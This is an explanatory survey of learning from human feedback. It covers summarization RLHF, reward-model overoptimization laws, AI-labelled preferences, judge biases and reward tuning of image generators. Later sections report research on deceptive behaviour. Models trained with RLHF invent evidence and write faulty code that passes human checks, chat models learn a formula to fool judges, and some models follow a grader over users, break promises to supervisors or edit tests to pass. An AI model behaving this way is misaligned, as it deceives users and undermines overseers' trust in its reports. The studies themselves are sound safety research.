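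They avoided news articles partly because the usual references were poor. On average, their labelers rated the first three sentences of an article 6.2 out of 7 and the reference summary 5.5. The researchers read 20 cases where the gap was large. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information not in the article. ROUGE would reward a model for reproducing both faults.

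The process began with a model that they had trained by likelihood to imitate the Reddit writers' summaries. They then repeated three steps:

1. Sample pairs of summaries from several models and the references, and have people pick the better one.
2. Train a reward model on all the comparisons so far.
3. Train the summarizer with reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score.

An earlier OpenAI project had found that its labelers and researchers disagreed about quality, so Stiennon and colleagues supervised the labeling closely. They hired people through a freelancing site and two labeling companies, paid them by the hour, trained them on shared examples and answered questions in a chat room. Before reading the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. The labeler then read the post and marked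 a preference on a nine-point scale.

The final dataset has 64,832 comparisons. Two labelers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. They also found that discarding uncertain labels, or labels from less reliable labelers, made the reward model worse.

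### The reward model and the KL penalty

Each reward model started as a copy of the supervised summarizer, with a new final layer that outputs one number. Stiennon and colleagues trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss and shifted its scores so that the reference summaries scored zero on average. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

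They used PPO for the reinforcement learning, a policy-gradient method that limits how much a single update can change the model. They reduced the reward by β times the model's KL divergence from the supervised model, a penalty that also kept the summaries varied. With β = 0.05, the 6.7-billion-parameter model ended at a divergence of 14, so the average penalty was 0.7 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a summary that scores 0.7 points higher than another is preferred 67% of the time, so moving this far from the supervised model was worthwhile only if it raised the reward considerably.

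### How people rated the results

Labelers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to the Reddit writers' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times its size and about 70% for the larger feedback-trained model. On a separate seven-point scale, 45% of the larger feedback-trained model's summaries received the top score, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit writers' summaries. The summaries improved most in how much of the important information they covered.

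Part of that improvement came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, which can include more within the 48-token limit. When Stiennon and colleagues adjusted for length, the larger model's estimated preference rate over the reference summaries fell to about 65%. Length explained roughly a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model.

The comparison with supervised training is also uneven. The labelers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, while the supervised models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for free. Paying the same people to write excellent summaries for a supervised model to imitate might have narrowed the gap. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not afford the experiment.

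The training carried over to news. The larger model averaged 5.25 out of 7 on news articles without being trained on any news summaries. This was close to the 5.4 of a model of the same size trained on news references, whose summaries were almost twice as long.

### Which measure keeps tracking judgment

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often ROUGE and other metrics gave the higher score to whichever of two summaries a labeler preferred. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a metric could not do well just by favoring the better model.

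| Measure | Pairs from 1.3B supervised model | Pairs from 6.7B supervised model | Pairs from 6.7B feedback-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| 1.3B reward model | 66% | 68% | 57% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 54% | 57% | 56% |

ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on the supervised models' summaries, roughly as often as a rule of always choosing the longer summary. On the feedback-trained model's summaries, it did no better than chance. The larger reward model's agreement with labelers also fell on these summaries, to 62%, but labelers agreed less with one another too, presumably because the remaining differences were small. The 62% is more notable because the summaries came from a model trained to maximize that reward model's score.

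Image quality measures had shown that a measure can predict preferences fairly well and still be a poor objective, so "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" also tested ROUGE and a reward model as objectives. It used best-of-N, drawing up to 2,048 summaries per post from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of summaries grew, selecting by ROUGE improved quality only slightly before making it worse. Selecting by the reward model kept improving quality for longer and reached a much higher level. Labelers rated best-of-N summaries about as highly as those from reinforcement learning when both had the same average reward.

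### Probing an opaque score

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models on altered summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the error in the landlord example, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, so it can't detect a swap that only reorders the words. When human editors had improved a summary, the reward model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and human judges preferred it 84% of the time.

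The tests also exposed weaknesses in the reward models. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Adding "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, raised the smaller model's score about two times in three. A likely cause is that most of the training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice. The larger model's score rose only a quarter of the time. Such tests find only flaws that somebody thought to look for, whereas ROUGE's definition makes it plain that it doesn't measure meaning.

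### Pushing the reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested stronger optimization by training a series of summarizers against an earlier reward model, each with a lower KL penalty. Summary quality rose at first, then levelled off and fell as the penalty weakened further, even though the reward model predicted that it would keep rising. At the weakest penalties, reward was negatively correlated with human preference.

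The published samples come from a model at a divergence of 250, compared with 14 to 18 for the final models. Nearly all follow one template, in which somebody "stubbornly" does something despite a "reasonable compromise offer", this is "negatively effecting" several areas of life, and the writer begs for help in misspelled slang. A reader can still tell roughly what each post was about. Parts of the template resemble what good summaries of advice posts contain, such as the conflict, its consequences and the request, and the optimizer seems to have combined them all. Later work fitted scaling laws to this kind of overoptimization.

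The same problem appears sooner with ROUGE. A model trained on ROUGE can improve only a little before higher scores stop corresponding to better summaries, while one trained on a reward model can improve a lot if training stops in time. Deciding when to stop takes more human comparisons, because the reward keeps rising even after the summaries stop improving.

### What each objective costs

ROUGE needs no preference labels and takes almost no time to compute, but it requires a reference summary for every training document. Most kinds of document have none, although news sites and Reddit users happened to supply hundreds of thousands. A reward model needs no references once trained, so Stiennon and colleagues could run reinforcement learning on posts whose summaries they had discarded.

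Training with a reward model also takes a lot of computation. Each final model used a million reward queries, about 15 for each of the 65,000 human comparisons, and each query ran a network as large as the summarizer. Training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

A hand-designed metric can work well if its references are good. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied BLEU, a metric similar to ROUGE, to general chatbot requests, using references written by strong language models. With five references per request, BLEU agreed with users' preferences 74% of the time, close to the 76% to 78% for two good reward models. With a single reference from a very small model, agreement fell to 61%, below the 65% achieved by always choosing the longer answer. Chang and colleagues also trained three models with BLEU as the reward. Two performed slightly worse than versions trained with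 a reward model, and one performed slightly better. Computing BLEU was up to 48 times faster than running the reward model.

Much of the judgment in that experiment comes from the models that wrote the references. Training also used only 5,000 requests, so the experiment doesn't show how well BLEU would work under heavy optimization. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where correct answers can take many forms. Chang and colleagues did not test it as a reward for summaries specifically.

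### Replacing the labelers with a model

A language model can also label the comparisons. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tried this on the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. They gave Google's PaLM 2 a post, two summaries and a description of good summaries, and had it write out its reasoning. They then recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. On pairs where the human labeler had been confident, PaLM 2 picked the same summary 78% of the time.

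Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, then used each to train a summarizer. People preferred the first summarizer to the supervised starting model 73% of the time and the second 71%. In a direct comparison, the two summarizers tied. Both wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and correcting for length reduced the rates to 61% and 59%. Lee and colleagues estimated that a label cost $0.67 from a person and $0.06 from a language model.

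The price gap has widened since. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, puts a human comparison at $1 or more as of 2026 and a model's at less than one cent. At those prices, a dataset as large as the one from Stiennon and colleagues would cost at least $65,000 from people and less than $650 from a model. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human labels with the much larger number of synthetic labels that the same money buys, assuming $1.30 per human label. Synthetic labels gave better results at small budgets. As budgets grew, human labels caught up when the goal was helpful answers but still trailed on the Reddit summaries.

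Labels can be cheaper still if a language model writes programs to judge the pairs instead of judging each pair itself. In *Codifying the Judge* (2026), 80 programs labeled 20,000 pairs for about a fiftieth of the cost of GPT-4's labels. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, models trained on the programs' labels scored about four points higher than those trained on GPT-4's. People can also read the programs, which restores some transparency to the labels, but not to the reward model trained on them.

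### Biases that more labels do not remove

The textbook's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while synthetic labels are the reverse. Noise averages out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns any consistent bias in the labels, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it.

The order of the options is one known source of bias. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. They dealt with this by asking twice, in both orders, and averaging. Formatting is harder to correct for. In a tiny sample from *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers and chose the version with headings and bullet points 57% of the time, while four of five model judges chose it almost every time.

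Model judges also have a length bias, as do human labelers and the reward models trained on their judgments. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) locates directions in a judge's internal activity that carry its length and position biases, and switches them off. Its ethics statement warns that the same directions could be used to strengthen the biases.

Removing the known biases would still leave the ones that an optimizer discovers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human judgment and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. After this training, the two kinds agreed with the large model almost equally well but differed greatly as rewards. Chat models trained against the immediate judges received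 ever higher scores from those judges and eventually lower scores from the large model, the same pattern that Stiennon and colleagues had seen. Chat models trained against the reasoning judges received very high scores from the large model too.

The reasoning took a lot of computation, since running the judges required 32 processors for about five days, as many as training the chat model. The high scores were also misleading, because the chat models had learned a formula for persuading judges that an answer was excellent when it did not do what the user had asked. With this formula, a model with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark. The benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, had played no part in the training. Liu and colleagues discovered the formula by reading the outputs.

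## How far a learned reward can be optimized

Stiennon and colleagues plotted how summary quality rose and then fell under stronger optimization, and they needed new human judgments for every point on the curve. Measuring how the turning point depends on the reward model's size or the number of comparisons it was trained on would take dozens of such curves, and few researchers can afford that many judgments.

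### A model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large, fixed reward model in place of people. The score from this "gold" model counts as the truth by definition. The experiment has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of answers, and the gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from those picks.
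3. The researchers optimize the language model against the proxy alone.
4. They score its answers with both models as optimization proceeds.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, where it was trained on human comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers kept a tenth of these for testing. They shifted the gold and proxy scores so that the starting language model averaged zero on both.

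They optimized with best-of-n and with PPO, and used d, the square root of the KL divergence, to measure how far each had moved the model. For best-of-n, the usual formula for the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

### The fitted curves

The gold score followed a different formula for each method:

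best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the proxy and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

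Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. The gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Losing the entire gain would take a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion answers per prompt. It is therefore hard to optimize far past the peak with best-of-n, whereas reinforcement learning can keep moving the model for as long as training runs.

Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason to expect a single peak. It proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one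 turning point as optimization against a proxy increases, so if it rises and then falls, it doesn't recover.

The gold score can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as the model moves away from the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to errors of this kind. Random error would shrink the gain but not reverse it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then on average 1 point above average on the gold scale, so selecting for higher proxy scores still helps, but half as much as the proxy predicts.

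Larger proxies did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy and β fell as the proxies grew, so larger proxies delayed the decline without speeding up the initial gain. More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000 even the larger proxies were hardly better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Making four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons instead of one reduced the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

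The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimization because it started out better.

At a given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It also applies only to KL penalties, and Laidlaw and colleagues got better protection by penalizing χ² divergence instead.

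Collecting new labels during training should help more. Training can split a total distance d into k rounds, each with a newly trained proxy. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and the distances add up, this raises the final gold score by β · d · log k. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it. The benefit is similar to that of a discriminator that keeps learning.

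Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gold score, and far more before the score began to fall, so a KL divergence of 10 doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. Rafael Rafailov and others found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, which shows that overoptimization doesn't require a separate reward model.

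### How much more comparisons can buy

The 2022 experiments gave no clean law for how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly as the smaller of √K and √(log M).

They derive it from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes any given response suitable with probability p. Whoever chooses the pairs to compare knows nothing about the rewards in advance. The expected gain over the starting model is then at most

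σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof bounds the gain twice. The starting model picks responses without information about their rewards, so the reward of its pick is normally distributed around the average. A standard inequality limits how far a change in the picking rule can raise an average when the KL divergence is at most K. For any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

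The bound from the data holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. A response that nobody compared has an average expected reward, so choosing it brings no expected gain. At best, therefore, one can pick the highest of about 2pM random draws, and the maximum of normal draws grows very slowly with their number. The same calculation as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, completes the proof.

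With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and no effective limit on K, 10,000 comparisons cap the gain at √(2 log 201), or about 3.26 standard deviations. A million comparisons raise the cap to about 4.45, and doubling the original cap would take about 82 billion comparisons. If the KL budget is 2, the cap is 2 standard deviations in all three cases.

The formula also suggests how far to optimize. At 10,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at K = 5.3, roughly the best of 550 answers. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and a larger K can't raise the cap. The bound doesn't predict the fall that Gao and colleagues measured, because it limits what any method could achieve even with ideal use of the data, and an ordinary proxy can do much worse. Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with enough comparisons, a suitable choice of pairs and an ideal proxy come within a constant factor of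 the cap.

They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt and up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score along the curve.

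For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Across the three proxy sizes, the √(log M) line explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels and about 95% to 96% when the researchers randomly reversed a third of the labels.

The evidence for the square root is weaker than the evidence for the logarithm. With the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), and the square root was clearly better only with the larger proxies. The number of prompts also grew in step with the number of comparisons, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts. The optimization methods included an idealized version of reinforcement learning, but they only reweighted existing responses and did not train a language model.

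### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

These laws concern how much a policy can eventually gain from a reward model. How fast it improves depends on the gap between the scores the reward model gives to different answers, since a larger gap produces a larger policy gradient. Accuracy doesn't measure this gap, only how often the reward model ranks two answers correctly. Suppose a policy gives two answers equal probability, and two reward models both rank them correctly. If the first scores the better answer 0.9 and the worse 0.1, while the second scores them 0.501 and 0.499, the first produces a gradient 400 times as large.

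*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that low reward variance slows optimization. Reward variance is the variance of the scores among answers that the current model is likely to give. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as this variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the lower bound on that time tenfold. The result holds for the true reward as well as the proxy, however accurate the proxy is.

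To test this, they trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They first put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would multiply the variance by 100.

| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
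| Proxy trained on the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy trained on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold ranking with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward raised the gold score much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on a proxy even raised the gold score more than training on the gold reward did. Across the rewards tested, the early rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

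High variance alone is not enough. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold score did not rise accordingly. When training on a proxy continued long enough, the gold score levelled off sooner than the proxy score and sometimes fell. Accuracy matters more for best-of-n, which uses only the reward's ranking of responses, so a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal there.

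The variance depends on the language model as well as the reward. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to a weak model's answers may give nearly equal scores to everything a strong model writes. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that the best one changed with the language model being trained, so a single leaderboard can't identify the best reward model for every project.

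### Why almost every proxy is hackable

For the cleaning robot, a proxy was unhackable only if it ranked all behaviour the same way as the true reward, or if either reward was constant. Skalse and colleagues proved that the same holds for any set of policies (ways of behaving) that includes some policy and every slight change to its action probabilities.

A proxy can rank every output correctly and still be hackable, because a model's average reward depends on how often it produces each output. Suppose three possible summaries have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 3. One model always writes the middle summary, while another writes the best one 45% of the time and the worst one 55% of the time. Switching from the first model to the second raises the average proxy reward from 1 to 1.35 but lowers the average true reward from 1 to 0.9.

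The general proof uses the fact that average reward is a sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. Unless two rewards point in the same direction, some change in the weights raises one average and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because the weights can still change slightly in every direction.

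For a finite list of policies, however, a proxy that is unhackable, not constant and not equivalent to the true reward always exists, provided the policies' weights do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition as a correction to the earlier result. Training changes a language model's probabilities almost continuously, so the result for finite lists offers little reassurance in practice.

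The theorem doesn't establish whether training will find the harmful change or how much harm it would do. In the example, the proxy and the true reward have the same optimum, which is to write the best summary every time. The proxies of Gao and colleagues were presumably all hackable too, yet the gold score rose considerably before it fell. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, partly because it treats a change that lowers the proxy and raises the true reward the same as the reverse. A dishwashing robot's reward counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes but solves climate change, though a robot is unlikely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization.

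### What a gold model leaves out

Human judgments can be wrong, unlike a gold reward, which is correct by definition. People may choose an answer that only appears to be what they want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their design. Aouad and colleagues added random noise to some labels, but this doesn't address the limitation because it doesn't imitate the weaknesses that people share. Gold and proxy models may also share errors that people would not make. If so, the measured decline would come later than it would with people.

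*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separately measured the training reward, people's verdicts, and whether the answer was correct. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. In another, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

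After reinforcement learning, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, depending on the task and reward, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. When the reward came from a model trained on judgments of similar arguments, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The language model had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. In the programming task, it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

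The time limits made these judges easier to fool, since three minutes is too short to read such a passage in full. But labelers often work quickly, and if their verdicts had been used as the gold score, the training would have looked successful.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can also learn about the process that scores it. One model might do what its developers want, while another does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two behave identically and get the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and measures it by changing what the model has learned about its grader.

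They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

gap = rate(grader wants it, users don't) − rate(users want it, grader doesn't)

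A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents must describe a conflict between the two. If they covered only the grader's preference, a model might adopt the style because it inferred that users liked it too.

The researchers applied the method to four stages of one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, without its safety training. The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run, whether the opposing preference came from users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed much less.

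In an honesty test from the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could complete its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set the roles were reversed. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both sets made the early version more honest than before, probably because they mention honesty so often. The difference between the rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

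These results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways. The graders in the documents were automatic code checkers, not models of human taste. Still, the method gave sensible results on two models known to cheat. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained both models, which learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned the cheating less thoroughly, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that behavior.

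## Image generators tuned for aesthetic score, with and without reward gradients

Sampling tokens blocks the reward gradient in a language model, but a diffusion model can learn from either a policy gradient or a reward gradient. In 2023, two groups tuned the same image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, to raise the same aesthetic score on the same 45 prompts, each the name of a common animal. One group used a policy gradient and the other used reward gradients, so comparing their results shows fairly directly how much the reward gradient helps.

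The score comes from a small network that LAION, a publisher of open image datasets, trained on human ratings from 1 to 10. The network scores an image from its CLIP features, without using the prompt. Most of the highest-rated images in its training data are artworks, and it seems to have learned to score artworks higher. When Clark and colleagues searched for the prompt wording that produced the highest-scoring images, they settled on "a stunning beautiful oil painting" of each animal.

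### DDPO: each denoising step as an action

A policy gradient needs the log-probability of each output. A language model computes this directly, but a diffusion model can reach the same image along too many denoising paths to sum their probabilities. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided the sum by treating each denoising step as a separate action, a method they called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

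At each step, the network predicts a mean μ for the next, slightly cleaner image, and the sampler adds normal noise ε scaled by a known amount σ. The log-probability of that step is a simple formula:

log p(next | current) = −‖next − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

Its slope with respect to μ is ε/σ. The reward arrives only when the image is finished, and every step on the path gets the same credit:

d/dθ E[r] = E[ r(final image) · sum over steps of d/dθ log p(next | current) ]

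DDPO's update moves each predicted mean towards the noise that the sampler added at that step if the image scores above average, and away from it if the image scores below. Much of that noise had little to do with the score, so it takes many images to isolate the changes that helped.

One round of training works like this:

1. Generate 256 images in 50 steps each, and keep the intermediate images.
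2. Score the finished images. Subtract the running average for each prompt and divide by its standard deviation.
3. Split the images into four batches and update the model once on each.

After the first update, the images come from a slightly outdated model. DDPO corrects for this by multiplying each step's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio to between 0.9999 and 1.0001, a much narrower range than reinforcement learning normally uses.

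The method needs only a number for each image. Black and colleagues used JPEG file size as one reward. For another, they had a vision-language model, LLaVA, describe the image, then compared the description with the prompt. The untuned model never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on that prompt alone would probably not have helped, but the model improved by learning from prompts with other animals and activities.

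Training on the aesthetic reward changed the model's images from realistic photographs to artistic drawings. The change carried over to animals outside the training list and, less strongly, to everyday objects.

### DRaFT: backpropagating through the sampler

Clark and colleagues called their method Direct Reward Fine-Tuning, or DRaFT. Their sampler draws random noise only at the start. The finished image is therefore a fixed function of that noise, the prompt and the model's parameters, and the chain rule applies to the whole calculation. During training, they generate an image, score it, backpropagate from the score through the sampler, and adjust the parameters to raise the score.

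Doing this naively takes far too much memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results from all 50 runs of a large network. DRaFT saves memory in two ways. First, it freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, which is called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer with a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights, while B and A with an inner dimension of 8 have 16,000 in total. Second, it uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only the image at the start of each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass.

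Clark and colleagues then found that they didn't need most of the backward pass. DRaFT-K generates the image in the usual 50 steps but backpropagates through only the last K, treating the output of the earlier steps as a fixed input. With K = 1, it needs so little memory that checkpointing is unnecessary.

DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version, computes extra reward gradients from each finished image. It adds the last step's small amount of noise back to the image, removes it again with the model, and backpropagates from the new image's score. Doing this twice per image, with different noise each time, made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1 with roughly 10% more computation.

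An earlier method, Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL), can be written as a variant of the same algorithm. It stops sampling at a random point near the end (in this comparison, within the last 20 of 50 steps), has the model predict the clean image in one step, and backpropagates from the score of that prediction. If it always stopped at the last step, it would be identical to DRaFT-1.

### The comparison on 45 animals

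DDPO reached an average aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries. Its developers reran the experiment for Clark and colleagues because the aesthetic results in the original DDPO paper contained a bug. DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster. A 200-fold reduction in reward queries would mean scoring about 250 images instead of 50,000.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the published DDPO experiments on this reward updated all of the denoising network's weights, while DRaFT trained only a LoRA addition. But a gap this large is hard to attribute to such details. It arises because DRaFT uses the aesthetic predictor's gradient, which shows how to change every part of the image to raise the score, while DDPO uses only the score.

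DDPO doesn't use less compute per image either, because it computes a gradient at all 50 denoising steps, while DRaFT-1 computes one only at the last step. Using the reward gradient usually saves queries but takes more memory, and DRaFT avoids most of that extra memory by cutting the backward pass short. A DDPO run of 50,000 images took about four hours on a v4-64 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. A small DRaFT run took about an hour and a half on four chips of the same generation.

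Both methods used existing human ratings, so neither needed new labels. The 200-fold speedup applies to raising the predictor's score, and not necessarily to making pictures that people like.

### Why a shorter backward pass works better

Backpropagating through the whole sampler gives the exact slope of the reward for a given starting noise, and cutting it short leaves out the effect of the earlier steps. One would expect the exact version to learn more per update and merely cost more. It learned less. Clark and colleagues trained several versions for 10,000 steps on HPSv2, a network that predicts which images people prefer:

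| Method | Steps in the backward pass | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | – | 0.270 |
| DRaFT | 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT | 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT | 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT | 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT | 1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 1, repeated with fresh noise | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 1, from a random late point | 0.343 |

The likely reason is exploding gradients. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by a matrix of slopes for each step it passes through. If each step enlarged the gradient by a fifth, ten steps would multiply it by about 6 and fifty steps by about 9,100. The measured gradients grew with K, and for K above 30 they were almost at right angles to the DRaFT-1 gradient. Limiting the size of each gradient made almost no difference to DRaFT-1. It helped the 50-step version a lot but didn't close the gap.

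Training only the last sampling step can change what an image depicts because the model uses the same weights at every step, so a change learned at the end also applies at the beginning. When the researchers switched the LoRA weights on for only the last two steps of sampling, the images barely changed. The weights had to be on for 10 to 20 steps before the images changed substantially.

### Collapse, and attempts to prevent it

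All the methods in the animal comparison improved the images at first, but with more training they collapsed to producing very similar high-scoring images. An average score doesn't measure this loss of variety, because a model that makes the same high-scoring image every time still gets a high average.

Clark and colleagues tried two ways of restoring variety, and neither worked well. They randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training so that the model could not rely on any particular weakness in it, but the model collapsed even with 95% switched off. They also added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, measured by pixel distance or LPIPS. With enough weight on the LPIPS term, the images became more varied, but their aesthetic scores fell and they looked overly stylized.

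They had more success with a related problem, which is that the model overfits to one reward. Here they trained on HPSv2 and checked the results with PickScore, another network that predicts human preferences, using three remedies:

- Early stopping uses a version of the model from partway through training.
- The KL penalty takes a simple form here. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their means, so the penalty reduces to the squared difference between the noise that the two models predict. The researchers computed it at the last step only.
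- LoRA scaling multiplies the learned weight change by a number below 1 after training, giving W + αBA.

LoRA scaling kept the best balance between the two scores. It also allows many values of α to be tried on a single trained model, while each strength of KL penalty requires a new training run. Clark and colleagues set α to 0.75 for their showcase model, which combined three rewards.

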